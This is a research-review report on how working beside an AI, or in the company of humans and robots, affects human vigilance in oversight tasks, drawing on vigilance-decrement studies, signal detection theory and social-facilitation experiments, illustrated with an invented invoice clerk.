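# How working beside an AI affects human vigilance in oversight tasks

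## What vigilance is and what it means to work beside an AI

In psychology, vigilance means keeping attention on a task in which the events that matter are rare and unpredictable. Psychologists have studied it since the 1940s, first in radar operators and later in people such as airport screeners and lifeguards. People who oversee AI now have much the same job. The AI system drafts, sorts or inspects many items and gets nearly all of them right, and a person has to catch the errors.

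A clerk who checks invoices might work beside an AI system that reads each invoice, enters the supplier, amount and tax code, and passes the entry to the clerk to approve or flag. In a week, the clerk might check two thousand entries, about a hundred of them wrong. The AI might also mark low-confidence entries, answer questions, or log the mistakes the clerk lets through. The question is whether working beside the AI makes the clerk more or less attentive.

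Much oversight depends on people in this position. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed agent systems (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) in 26 domains and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

### The clock test and the vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips from German submarines. Although they were well trained and had good reason to try hard, they missed more blips the longer they watched, as the National Research Council's *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

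Mackworth built a simple imitation of the job. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface in equal steps, one each second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred steps, and the watcher had to report every skip. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour rest in between. Most later laboratory tasks have also used rare signals at unpredictable moments and a long watch without pauses.

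Detection fell after the first half-hour and stayed low. The National Research Council's chapter reports an initial fall of about 10 percent, then a gentler decline over the rest of the two hours. Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for a drop in detection or speed as a watch goes on. Researchers have since found it with many kinds of displays. At least half of the loss usually comes within 15 minutes, and the decline is typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

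Mackworth also found two remedies. A half-hour break fully restored performance, and telling people how they were doing helped too. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, have since confirmed that feedback helps, though how much it helps varies with the watcher's cognitive ability.

Of the remedies tested, a telephone call came closest to company. In one version of the test, the watcher also had to listen for instructions by phone. Waiting for the call made performance worse overall, but when a single message after an hour encouraged the watcher to try harder, detection rose sharply. Shalev describes the message as motivating. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in their review *The vigilance decrement*, group the call with the rest break as a salient interruption, and add that urging people to be especially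 attentive had no effect. If encouragement caused the improvement, a coworker would have to care about the result, or seem to, to have the same effect, whereas if the interruption caused it, a ringing phone with nobody on the line might have worked as well. Another condition gives some support to the interruption explanation. Mackworth warned some watchers to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display crossed a "danger zone", and the warning changed nothing.

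These findings may apply only partly to the invoice clerk, who can stop, reread an entry, or get up for coffee. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues report in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) that people do better when they control the pace. They also note a study of mammogram inspection in which sensitivity to signs of cancer did not fall with time. The psychologist Peter Hancock goes further, arguing that the decrement is largely an artefact of experimenters imposing a watch on people who did not choose it. Hemmerich and colleagues answer that similar declines appear in automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. The decrement is therefore common outside the laboratory, but not inevitable.

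People detect signals more slowly and less accurately when items arrive faster, even when experimenters keep the share of signals constant. An AI can raise the pace, since AI agents can work faster than anyone can read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats output that exceeds what people can review as a main reason oversight weakens.

### Why attention fades, and what company might do about it

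Explanations of the decrement fall into three broad families, and they disagree about whether a coworker should help.

Overload theories hold that watching is hard work because holding attention on a sparse display uses up limited mental resources faster than the watcher can replace them. Grier and colleagues (2003) point to the heavy mental workload that people report in vigilance tasks, which fits a drain on resources better than growing drowsiness. If this is right, a coworker who talks or needs watching adds to the workload and should make vigilance decline faster. A coworker who takes over part of the checking should slow the decline, and one who sits quietly should make little difference.

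Underload theories attribute lapses in vigilance to boredom. The task is too dull to hold the person's attention, so they think about other things while working mechanically. On this view, conversation should help, even small talk, as long as it isn't too distracting. An AI that takes over most of the work should make vigilance worse, because it removes the activity that kept the person engaged. This is nearly the opposite of what overload theories predict, and it concerns the arrangement that most organisations are buying.

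According to motivational accounts, people keep up their effort as long as the benefits outweigh the costs. In one version, the opportunity-cost model, the costs include whatever else the mind could be doing. Reteig, van den Brink and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining attention for a prolonged period of time increases temporal variability*, give appreciation from others as an example of a benefit. A coworker who notices good work should therefore help, while an entertaining one gives the mind something else to do. A coworker who has already checked an invoice reduces the likely benefit of checking it again. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) makes the related point that people who oversee AI need the motivation to stay attentive, as well as an understanding of the system and the power to step in.

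Experiments that vary task difficulty have not settled why vigilance declines. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which harder tasks produced a steeper decline, as overload theories predict, and others in which people did worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once. One experiment found a decline under light and heavy load but not under moderate load, though this pattern has not always replicated. Esterman and Rothlein (2019), in *Models of sustained attention*, consider it a serious problem for a strict depletion theory that performance sometimes declines more on easier tasks.

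*Recent theoretical, neural, and clinical advances in sustained attention research* (Fortenbaugh, DeGutis and Esterman) describes two experiments with different pay schemes. Small rewards paid along the way raised performance throughout, but it still declined over time. A possible $18 prize that participants could still win until the end of a ten-minute run eliminated the decline. This result is hard to reconcile with the theory that vigilance declines because a limited mental resource runs out.

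Ten minutes is short, however. Reteig and colleagues had people look for slightly shortened lines for 80 minutes without a break, and analysed data from 21 of them. After an hour, the experimenters unexpectedly offered €30 to anyone who outperformed at least 65% of the other participants in the time remaining. Reported motivation returned to its starting level and stayed there, but detection recovered only partly, then fell to its lowest point of the session in the last ten minutes. Wanting to do well seems to be nearly enough for ten minutes but clearly not enough after an hour, and reviewers work for hours. In their editorial *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) conclude that no single framework yet explains the decrement. There is therefore no general prediction for how company affects vigilance, and one has to ask how a particular coworker changes the load,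 the boredom and the stakes.

### Catching more errors without seeing better

If the clerk catches more errors after starting to work beside the AI, the clerk may be paying closer attention or may have started to flag anything that looks slightly odd. Telling these apart requires a few terms and some arithmetic.

Flagging a faulty invoice is a hit, letting one through is a miss, and flagging a sound one is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of faulty items flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items flagged.

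Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse such decisions, assumes that each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faulty items give more on average, but the two groups overlap: some sound invoices look odd and some faulty ones look fine. The reviewer flags an item when the evidence passes a threshold. As Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain, two separate quantities then govern performance. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average faulty item and the average sound one, and it expresses how well the reviewer can tell them apart. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold, or how much evidence the reviewer wants before flagging. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

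d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.69) is about 0.50, z(0.06) is about −1.55 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag.

Here are four invented weeks for the clerk, each with 100 faulty invoices and 1,900 sound ones.

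| Week | Faulty invoices flagged | Sound invoices flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrives | 50 | 38 | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| With the AI, flagging more freely | 69 | 114 | 2.05 | 0.53 |
| With the AI, telling items apart better | 69 | 38 | 2.55 | 0.78 |
| With the AI, approving half the invoices unread | 25 | 19 | 1.65 | 1.50 |

In the first week the hit rate is 0.50 and the false-alarm rate 0.02, so d' is 0 − (−2.05), or 2.05. In the second the clerk catches 19 more errors, and a manager who counted only those would be delighted. But the false-alarm rate has tripled to 0.06, and d' comes to 0.50 + 1.55, which is 2.05 again. The clerk is no better at telling a bad invoice from a good one and has merely lowered the bar. That may still be worth doing. Nineteen more errors caught for 76 more needless queries is a bargain if a wrong payment costs a great deal and a query takes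 a minute. It is just not evidence of sharper attention. The third week is, since the same 69 hits come with no extra false alarms. (Its c falls as well, because c measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages, and the midpoint has moved.)

In the last week, the clerk judges the invoices they read just as they did in the first week, but half go through unread. Hits and false alarms therefore both halve, and the formulas give a lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. Klein and Feltmate warn that spells of inattention are hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two changes.

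Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether people on watch become less able to detect signals or more reluctant to report them. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter criterion for reporting and no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor found that sensitivity fell. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, which Klein and Feltmate summarise, seemed to favour a real loss of sensitivity. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, and sensitivity dropped in the great majority, with an average effect size of 0.73. But people on watch often raise hardly any false alarms from the start. As Skinner and Giesbrecht point out, a false-alarm rate near zero cannot fall much further, so growing reluctance to report signals shows up only as fewer hits, which lowers the calculated sensitivity.

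Two recent experiments avoid parts of this problem. McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, had 356 people judge the gap between pairs of small marks, 40 pairs a minute, in visual noise meant to encourage a loss of sensitivity. The gaps varied in size, which helps to separate lapses from hard judgements, because a person who misses a very wide gap was probably not attending. Over time people became more reluctant to respond and lapsed more often, but there was decisive evidence against any loss of sensitivity. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, asked for a "short" or "long" judgement on every image in a stream, so that they could see when someone failed to respond. Hits and false alarms fell together, the criterion rose, and sensitivity did not reliably change.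 Failures to respond also became more common, but they did not cause the shift in criterion.

This is moderately good news for the hope that a coworker could help. If tired reviewers can still tell good items from bad ones when they look, then they are becoming less ready to flag items and are looking less, and a coworker could plausibly affect both. However, judging gaps and durations is quite different from reading invoices or code, and the same may not hold where reviewers have to reason about each item.

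### Six things an AI coworker can be

In this report, an AI coworker is an AI system or robot that is present while a person works. This definition covers several quite different arrangements.

| Form | In the invoice office | What it might change |
|---|---|---|
| Silent company | Runs nearby on some other job and takes no notice of the clerk | General alertness |
| Evaluator | Scores the clerk's decisions and reports the misses | The stakes of each decision, and worry about being judged |
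| Conversation partner | Talks with the clerk during the session | Boredom, but also distraction |
| Independent coactor | Checks a separate pile of invoices | Pace, and a sense of how one compares |
| First checker | Inspects each invoice and shows its verdict before the clerk looks | How many errors are left, and how hard the clerk searches |
| Supervised system | Produces the entries that the clerk has to check | What the clerk expects to find, and how much there is to do while waiting |

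An AI that keeps a person silent company, without judging their performance, is a "mere presence." An AI evaluator, which can see or judge how well the person is doing, is an "evaluative presence." Psychologists have long studied both kinds of presence in human groups as part of research on social facilitation, the tendency of people to do better on easy tasks and worse on hard ones when others are present. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) discusses AI evaluators called "guardian agents," which would watch for signs that a user's oversight is failing and alert the user. It also suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them.

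An AI coactor works independently on the same kind of task as the person, so the clerk's own pile contains as many errors as before. An AI first checker inspects an item before the person does, and the person then inspects the same item after seeing the AI's result. Researchers call this sequential checking. If the AI corrects the errors it finds, it also lowers their prevalence, meaning the share of reviewed items that contain an error, and rarity itself can make errors easier to miss.

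When a person's job is to supervise the AI, they may have long stretches with nothing to do. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, said their attention often moved elsewhere while the agent worked.

Real products mix these forms. A coding assistant can write a program, test it, explain it and chat about it within a few minutes, so it is hard to tell from its overall effect on a programmer's attention which part was responsible. Laboratory experiments can vary one part at a time, but are less realistic. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most empirical work on oversight uses artificial checking tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning.

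Three further terms describe ways a reviewer can do too little. Automation complacency means monitoring a reliable automated system less than its actual error rate and the stakes call for. Automation bias means accepting an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence oneself. Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than one would alone.

Writers on AI oversight often use these terms loosely. For example, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* counts a reviewer's failure to maintain an independent understanding of the task as automation bias, though this overlaps with complacency. In the invoice office, complacency, automation bias and social loafing can all lead to the same wrong payment, and the record of approvals won't show which one caused it. A researcher could look for complacency by checking how often the clerk opened the original invoice. To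 test for automation bias, the researcher could compare the clerk's decisions on the same faulty entry with and without the AI's approval. To test for social loafing, the researcher could compare the clerk's effort on a shared pile with their effort on a pile that is theirs alone.

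## How human company affects people on watch

For more than a century, psychologists have studied how company, mostly that of another person, affects work. In 1898 Norman Triplett observed that cyclists rode faster against rivals than alone, then tested children winding fishing reels as fast as they could. Later experimenters found that company sometimes helped performance and sometimes hurt it. Seitchik, Brown and Harkins recount in *Social Facilitation* (2015) that a psychologist who reviewed the field in 1935 could not say when company would help and when it would hurt.

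### Arousal, judgement and distraction

In 1965 Robert Zajonc proposed an explanation for both outcomes. He argued that the presence of other people raises a person's arousal, which makes that person more likely to give the dominant response, meaning the one they were already most likely to give. Company therefore improves performance on easy or well-practised tasks, where the dominant response is usually right, and harms it on hard or unfamiliar tasks, where that response is usually wrong.

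Zajonc's theory is compatible with company making someone on watch either better or worse at catching errors, because it isn't obvious which response is dominant. An experienced clerk may spot a wrong tax code almost automatically, and company should then strengthen that habit. But a clerk who checks two thousand entries a week approves nearly all of them, so the strongest habit may be approval. Strengthening that habit would produce fewer false alarms and more misses.

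Nickolas Cottrell objected in 1968 that company affects people because of what they have learned to expect from it. Working in front of others, or beside them, often ends in praise or embarrassment, and anticipating either one raises people's arousal. On this account, a coworker who can't tell how well the clerk is doing should have little effect.

In Robert Baron's explanation, another person's presence distracts the worker from the task. The competing demands on attention either raise arousal or overload attention, so the worker concentrates on the most central information and neglects the rest. This narrower focus is useful when the rest is irrelevant. It would help the clerk notice a wrong total in the usual box, but make it harder to notice that a familiar supplier's address had changed.

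Seitchik and colleagues favour a fourth explanation, which Harkins calls "mere effort". People who expect someone to judge them want to do well, so they put more effort into whichever approach comes to mind first. Harkins showed this with puzzles that ask for a word linking three others. For "lapse, elephant, vivid" the answer is "memory", and people find it by running through close associates of each word. People who expected evaluation solved more of these easy puzzles. For "note, river, blood" the answer is "bank", which is only weakly associated with each word, and generating close associates suppresses it. People who expected evaluation did worse on puzzles like this because they put more effort into generating close associates.

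Under the mere effort account, a motivated person will also correct a wrong first response if they recognise that it is wrong, know the right one and have time to give it. Being evaluated should therefore help a clerk catch errors that are recognisable on a second look. But if an error shows only when someone compares three invoices from the same supplier, an anxious clerk may just add up each total more carefully and miss it.

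Seitchik and colleagues admit that researchers are no closer to isolating the process responsible than they were a hundred years ago. But the explanations differ on whether company has any effect when the other person cannot judge the work, and experimenters can test that.

### How large the effects are

The effects of company on performance are small. *Social facilitation* (Bond and Titus, 1983) combined 241 studies with nearly 24,000 participants and found that the presence of others accounted for between 0.3% and 3% of the variation in performance in a typical experiment. At 3%, the average person in company does better than about 64% of people working alone. At 0.3%, the figure is about 54%, where 50% would mean no effect.

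Company made people faster at simple tasks, and slower and less accurate at complex ones, much as Zajonc had predicted. Their accuracy at simple tasks improved only slightly, and Bond and Titus warned that this gain might disappear if enough researchers had left null results unpublished. This uncertainty matters for oversight because most watches require accuracy at simple judgements. Zajonc's theory has trouble explaining why physiological arousal rose only when the task was complex, and Cottrell's has trouble explaining why the effects of company had little to do with whether people feared evaluation.

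Seitchik and colleagues blame the second of these on haphazard experiments, in which it was often unclear who participants thought would see their results. In 96 of the 241 studies, the experimenter was in the room with people who were supposedly working alone, and in 52 of those they could see the experimenter. Bernard Guerin reviewed the evidence on mere presence in 1993, starting with 313 studies, and judged that only 18 tested it properly. Eleven of the 18 found an effect. In most of these, participants knew that someone would look at their results afterwards. When Seitchik and colleagues excluded such cases, only four of the experiments that measured performance remained.

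### When a partner can hear the misses

Between January 1961 and June 1962, the US Army's human research unit at Fort Bliss, Texas, tested about 600 National Guard trainees on a display much like Mackworth's clock. Twenty red lamps in a ring lit up one after another, and the trainee pressed a button whenever a lamp failed to light. Bergum and Lehr (1963), in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, report three experiments in which some trainees sat in pairs for 90 minutes. The partners could talk about anything except the signals, and the researchers scored each person separately. None of the three experiments found that paired trainees detected significantly more signals than trainees who sat alone, and the detection rate fell over time in both groups.

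Supervision by an officer worked much better. Bergum and Lehr list supervision, rest breaks and joint monitoring by two people as the three most effective of the many conditions they tried. Zajonc counted their supervision results as evidence for his theory, but the results fit Cottrell's theory at least as well, since an officer can judge a trainee, while a fellow trainee has little reason to.

Klinger (1969), in *Feedback effects and social facilitation of vigilance performance*, thought that the conversation might have distracted people and so masked a benefit of pairing. He banned talking and varied what the partners could learn about each other. He paid 48 male students to watch a light that flashed every three seconds and press a switch whenever a flash seemed brighter than the others. There were 20 brighter flashes in 50 minutes. Each student took part twice, a week apart, once alone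 and once with a partner, in random order. Partners could see each other, but a screen hid each one's light from the other, and their brighter flashes came at different times.

Half the students had no way of knowing how they or their partners were doing. For the other half, a buzzer behind each student sounded whenever he missed a signal, and partners could hear each other's buzzers. Klinger never told them to compete or to pay attention to each other's mistakes. The table gives the average number of signals missed out of 20, combining the students who began alone with those who began in a pair.

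| | Alone | With a partner |
|---|---|---|
| No buzzers | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Buzzers announced each miss | 2.5 | 1.4 |

A partner's presence reduced misses by about two-fifths when the buzzers were on, but made almost no difference without them. With the buzzers on, the benefit was much the same in each third of the session. Students who missed fewer signals tended, if anything, to raise fewer false alarms, so they were not simply pressing the switch more often.

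Klinger concluded that a coworker improves a person's performance only when the coworker can find out how well the person did. His data support this less firmly than the table suggests. Finding a clear effect in one group and none in another does not establish that the two effects differ, and when Klinger compared them directly, the difference was marginal (z = 1.86). Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in sixteen. The sound of a second buzzer in the room might also have brought a student's attention back to the task, as the telephone call may have done for Mackworth's watchers, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation because partners missed only one or two signals a session.

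Among students working alone, those with a buzzer that alerted them to their misses missed 2.5 signals, and those without one missed 4.5. The buzzer seems to have prevented about two misses, and a partner who could hear it about one more. Much of the benefit of a watchful coworker may therefore come from learning about one's own misses, which can help a person whether or not anyone else hears about them.

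Harkins's own work contradicts Klinger on mere company. Two of the four experiments that passed the strictest test were his, published in 1987, and one of them used a vigilance task. Participants worked either alone or beside a coactor, another person doing the same task, and Harkins led half of each group to believe that nobody would ever be able to evaluate their work. People did better when they thought someone could evaluate them. They also did better beside a coactor, even when they thought nobody could evaluate them. A later experiment by Szymanski, Garczynski and Harkins is closer to Klinger's result. People who thought that both the experimenter and a coactor could judge them outperformed people who thought only one of the two could.

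### Fewer false alarms, but perhaps no fewer misses

Victoria Claypoole and James Szalma returned to the question with newer vigilance tasks. In the first of three studies, *Examining Social Facilitation In Vigilance* (2017), people raised fewer false alarms and responded faster when a supervisory figure was present.

A supervisor both keeps people company and judges them. *Facilitating Sustained Attention* (Claypoole and Szalma, 2018) tested these effects separately by having 132 people keep watch for 24 minutes, either alone, with someone merely present, or with someone evaluating them. Evaluation significantly reduced the proportion of false alarms compared with working alone, but mere presence produced no significant improvement. This is roughly what Cottrell would have expected, and it agrees with Klinger.

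The third study is harder to fit with the first two. In *Independent Coactors May Improve Performance And Lower Workload*, Claypoole and Szalma (2018) had 100 people complete a 24-minute watch, either alone or beside a coactor who worked independently and was really the experimenters' assistant. People with a coactor raised fewer false alarms. They also found the work less demanding, although Claypoole and Szalma had expected company to make it more demanding. Stress did not differ between the two groups.

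Klinger's students did no better with a partner who couldn't learn their scores, but Claypoole and Szalma's participants did better beside a coactor. This may be because, as Seitchik and colleagues point out, even a coactor who never judges anyone gives both the experimenter and the participant someone to compare the participant with. Or the two results may not conflict, because Klinger found no effect on misses, while Claypoole and Szalma found fewer false alarms. Klinger's group of 24 students without buzzers was also too small to rule out a small effect.

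Oversight usually exists to prevent misses, so the difference between misses and false alarms matters a great deal. Before the AI arrived, the clerk in the earlier example flagged 50 of 100 faulty invoices and 38 of 1,900 sound ones, for a d' of 2.05. Suppose a supervisor sits down nearby and the false alarms halve to 19. If the clerk still catches 50 faulty invoices, d' rises to 2.33. This improvement saves 19 queries, but just as many wrong payments go out as before. If the clerk has only become more cautious, d' stays at 2.05 and the number of faulty invoices caught falls to about 39, so the supervisor's presence has let through 11 more errors. *Vigilance and Target Detection* notes that false alarms normally decline along with hits during a watch, so a low false-alarm rate is not a reliable sign of alertness.

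An audience might affect false alarms more than misses, plausibly because false alarms are easier to see, though none of these experiments tested this explanation. A false alarm is a visible action, while a miss looks exactly like a correct decision to do nothing unless the observer already knows where the errors are. Someone who worries about being judged therefore has more reason to avoid false alarms. In Klinger's experiment, buzzers made every miss known to the room, and the errors that fell were misses. If this explanation is right, an evaluator who cannot recognise missed errors could make a reviewer more reluctant to flag things but no better at noticing errors.

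### Why two people catch more than one

Two people who inspect the same items will usually catch more errors than one, even if company has no effect on either of them. Say that each has a probability p of catching a given error, and that whether one catches it is independent of whether the other does. Both will miss it with probability (1 − p)², so the probability that at least one catches it is:

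1 − (1 − p)²

If two clerks each catch 50 of the 100 faulty invoices, they should catch about 75 between them. Each also flags 38 sound invoices by mistake, and together they flag about 75. Scoring the pair as a single reviewer gives a d' of 2.43, compared with 2.05 for each clerk alone, although neither clerk has become better at telling bad invoices from good ones.

The pair could outperform a single clerk even if working together made both clerks considerably worse. Each clerk's hit rate would have to fall from 50% to about 29% before the pair lost its advantage. A pair's combined total is therefore very poor evidence of how attentive its members are.

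One of the most encouraging results on human company comes from *The Independence and Interdependence of Coacting Observers in Regard to Performance Efficiency*, a 2016 study in the journal *Human Factors*. Participants monitored a simulated drone display for flight paths that would end in a collision, and pairs working independently side by side detected significantly more of these paths than single observers did. But comparing a group with one person can't show whether company sharpened each member's attention or the group caught more only because more people were watching. To find out, researchers would have to compare each member with a person working alone, or compare the pair with the combined results of two people in separate rooms.

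In their first experiment, Bergum and Lehr scored some pairs of trainees jointly and scored the partners in other pairs individually. The jointly scored pairs kept up a high detection rate for the full 90 minutes, while the individually scored partners did no better than isolated trainees. Pooling the partners' detections would produce this pattern, but the jointly scored trainees could also talk to each other about the signals, so scoring wasn't the only difference between the two sets of pairs.

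The reports of how people felt are easier to interpret, since each person fills in their own questionnaire. In the 2016 study, paired observers were less distressed after the task than solitary ones and rated the workload about the same. In an earlier drone-monitoring experiment, *Team Vigilance* (Garcia, Baldwin and colleagues, 2011) also found less distress in teams, but team members reported a higher workload than single operators. Company seems to make a watch less unpleasant. It is less clear whether company also makes the work easier, because these two studies and Claypoole and Szalma's coactor study each found a different effect on workload.

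The pooling formula also overstates what a real pair will catch if the partners' results are correlated. Bergum and Lehr found strong correlations between partners' detection rates (0.71 when signals were frequent and 0.77 when they were rare) and suggested that it may matter who works with whom. If both clerks catch 70% of errors in half of all pairs, and both catch 30% in the other half, the average clerk still catches 50%, but the average pair catches 71% instead of 75%. The loss is greater if both clerks find the same invoices difficult, and if they miss exactly the same ones, the second clerk adds nothing. Independence is also doubtful when one checker sees the other's verdict first, as people often do when the other checker is an AI.

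Some pairs do achieve more than pooling can explain. Brennan and Enns (2014), in *When two heads are better than one*, had pairs of friends do a visual counting task separately and as a team, and then applied a test based on response times. If the two members of a team are merely racing each other, with the faster one answering for both, then for any time t:

P(team has answered by t) ≤ P(first member has answered by t) + P(second member has answered by t)

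The probabilities on the right come from the sessions in which each person worked alone, so a team that breaks this limit must be gaining something from working together. The Psychonomic Society's *When two talking heads are better than two flips of a coin* reports that the teams did gain from interaction, and that closer friends gained more. But counting objects is a short task that rewards cooperation, quite unlike waiting an hour for a signal. Vigilance researchers could most usefully borrow Brennan and Enns's method of comparing teams with this limit.

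### Failed replications

People who hope an AI's presence will sharpen a reviewer's attention probably assume that a person's presence would. Irfan, Kennedy and colleagues (2018) tested that assumption in *Social Psychology and Human-Robot Interaction*. They planned to compare the effects of two robots, and first wanted to confirm that a human observer made a difference.

In Irfan and colleagues' first experiment, 45 people matched coloured shapes on a tablet and then answered questions about a short story, alone or with an observer in the room. The observer had no significant effect on speed, accuracy or recall. For the second experiment, the researchers moved the observer closer, chose a harder task and paid people for correct answers. The 31 participants added up numbers in their heads for five minutes, while a supposed software bug showed them each answer in advance. They cheated in 24%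 of rounds with the observer sitting at the same table and 22% without. Error rates in the honest rounds were also similar, at 12% and 10%. The researchers did not go on to test the robots.

These experiments were too small to show that company has no effect. The first, with groups of 25 and 20, had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect at the top of Bond and Titus's range. People with an observer matched shapes slightly faster, averaging 1.58 seconds against 1.70 for those alone. That difference is about a third of a standard deviation, close to the largest effects in the meta-analysis, but with so few people it could easily be chance. Accuracy had almost no room to improve, since people who worked alone were already right 98% of the time. None of the tasks was a long watch. The experiments do rule out, at least for these tasks, an effect large enough to show up reliably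 in a few dozen people.

Later work has also cast doubt on some of the founding evidence. Triplett's fishing-reel experiment appears in textbooks as the first demonstration of social facilitation, but Wolfgang Stroebe's reanalysis found no significant difference. Zajonc supported his theory with an experiment on cockroaches, which ran faster on a simple course and slower through a maze when other cockroaches were present. FORRT's *Social Facilitation*, an entry in an open teaching resource, describes a 2020 replication in which the cockroaches were slower on both when in company.

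The meta-analysis may also overstate effects because null results went unpublished. A standard check is to calculate how many unseen null results would make a finding non-significant. The finding passes if that number is more than five times the number of known effects, plus ten. Irfan and colleagues apply this check to Bond and Titus's conclusion that company slows people down on complex tasks. That conclusion rests on 54 effects, so the threshold is 280, but 160 null results would be enough to make it non-significant.

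The evidence is more favourable for physical tasks. In a newer review of 82 studies with 7,008 participants, van Meurs, Greve and Strauss found that company generally improved performance on tasks that depend on physical condition but had mixed effects on tasks that need coordination under time pressure. They looked only at movement, so their findings may not apply to people on watch, who barely move.

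Oddly, people who had worked alone in Irfan and colleagues' second experiment reported feeling more closely observed than those who had shared a table with an observer. Their ratings at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 2.69, compared with 1.75 for those who had been observed. Irfan and colleagues suspect that taking part in a study makes people feel watched whether or not anyone is there, so an observer adds little to that feeling. An observer may also add little for a clerk whose software already logs every approval.

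## Whether an AI or robot counts as company

Human company has small effects on performance, and in Klinger's experiment a partner clearly helped only when the partner could hear the watcher's misses. An AI coworker might lack even these effects. People might not experience it as company, and then its mere presence would do nothing. Even if they did, they might not care how it judged their work, and then it would have little effect as an evaluator.

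To find out what makes an artificial companion count as company, experimenters have varied how human it looks, whether it moves, whether it seems to be watching, and whether people believe a human controls it. Most used short puzzles and few used vigilance tasks, so their results are a poor guide to how well a clerk will perform halfway through a long afternoon.

### Looks and movement

In *Does the Presence of Social Agents Improve Cognitive Performance on a Vigilance Task?* (2015), Mandell, Smith and their colleagues expected a companion to have more effect if it seemed to have a mind. They first asked people how much a human, a robot and a nonsocial object had inner states such as emotions and preferences. The more human the agent looked, the more of a mind people attributed to it. In a second experiment, people did a vigilance task, and their performance didn't depend on how much of a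 mind they attributed to the agent.

Melissa Smith (2016), in *The Effect of Perceived Humanness in Non-Human Agents on Social Facilitation*, followed this up with five agents ranging from less to more human. She expected performance on the vigilance task to be steadily better with more human agents. Instead, every agent improved performance except one, a blend of 70% human and 30% robot. People who did the task with that agent also showed a significant vigilance decrement.

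Smith then tested three possible reasons. People may find it hard to look away from an almost human face. Deciding whether it is a person or a machine may use up mental resources needed for the vigilance task. Or the face may be novel. Each is a form of distraction, so the result fits Baron's account of company better than Zajonc's, in which a more convincing companion should raise arousal more.

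Smith's thesis is the most favourable evidence that an AI's mere presence could help someone on watch. Its result is a little surprising, because Klinger, and later Claypoole and Szalma, found no significant benefit from a human who was merely present. Perhaps Smith's agents helped for a reason unrelated to company, such as giving people something to look at during a dull task. An experimenter could test this by including an object that is just as interesting to look at but nobody would mistake for company.

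Sutskova, Senju and Smith (2023), in *Cognitive Impact of Social Virtual Reality*, included such an object, though not in a vigilance task. They had 103 people wear a headset and solve visual puzzles on a large screen in a virtual room. Some shared the room with a humanlike figure, some with a camera on a tripod, and the rest with only an office fan, which turned whenever the figure or camera would have. About half of each group believed a person might watch them during the session, and the others believed an AI might.

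On difficult puzzles, people got 81% right with the humanlike figure in the room, 91% with the camera and 88% with the fan. The figure lowered performance whether people thought a human or an AI controlled it. Since the fan moved in the same way, movement alone can't explain the drop. A humanlike body does seem to affect people in virtual reality, and in this case it made them perform worse.

A much less humanlike robot had weaker effects. In *Robotic Presence*, Kim, Domova and colleagues (2022) tested 113 people online in a simulated scene with a sheet of paper on a desk. People compared numbers, did arithmetic and memorised words, either alone, next to a recorded video of a human observer, or next to a small cylindrical robot. The robot either stayed still or moved around, and in some versions it had blinking eyes.

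The eyes made no difference to speed or accuracy, but movement made some. People took about 21 seconds to recall an easy list of words next to a moving robot, compared with about 27 next to a still one. However, company of any kind had no consistent advantage over working alone. Most people said they had not noticed the robot, had paid it little attention or had tried not to look at it. Only 22 of 93 felt they were being evaluated.

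A robot in the same room may be harder to ignore. Kim and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Riether and colleagues that reproduced the classic pattern of social facilitation with a humanlike robot. The robot also made people feel more closely monitored than a human observer did. In a 2014 experiment, people performed worse with a more humanlike robot than with a less humanlike one, but the experiment did not test anyone working alone. Kim and colleagues used Riether's number task and did not find the same pattern, but their robot was a cartoon in a browser window, which is a weak test of how a physical robot would affect people.

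Giving an AI a humanlike appearance therefore doesn't seem worthwhile as a way to keep reviewers alert. In these experiments it sometimes made no difference and was sometimes harmful, and none of them showed people doing steadily better as their companion became more humanlike.

### Whether people have to believe a human is there

Earlier experiments with virtual observers conflict on whether people must think a human controls the observer for it to affect their performance. In 2003 Hoyt, Blascovich and Swinth found that virtual observers harmed performance on an unfamiliar task when people thought other humans controlled them, but not when people thought a computer did. In 2007 Zanbaka and colleagues found that observers people knew were computer-controlled harmed performance on difficult arithmetic, as a real person did. The same year, Park and Catrambone found the full classic pattern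 with an animated head that they introduced as an artificial intelligence: people worked faster on easy tasks and slower on hard ones.

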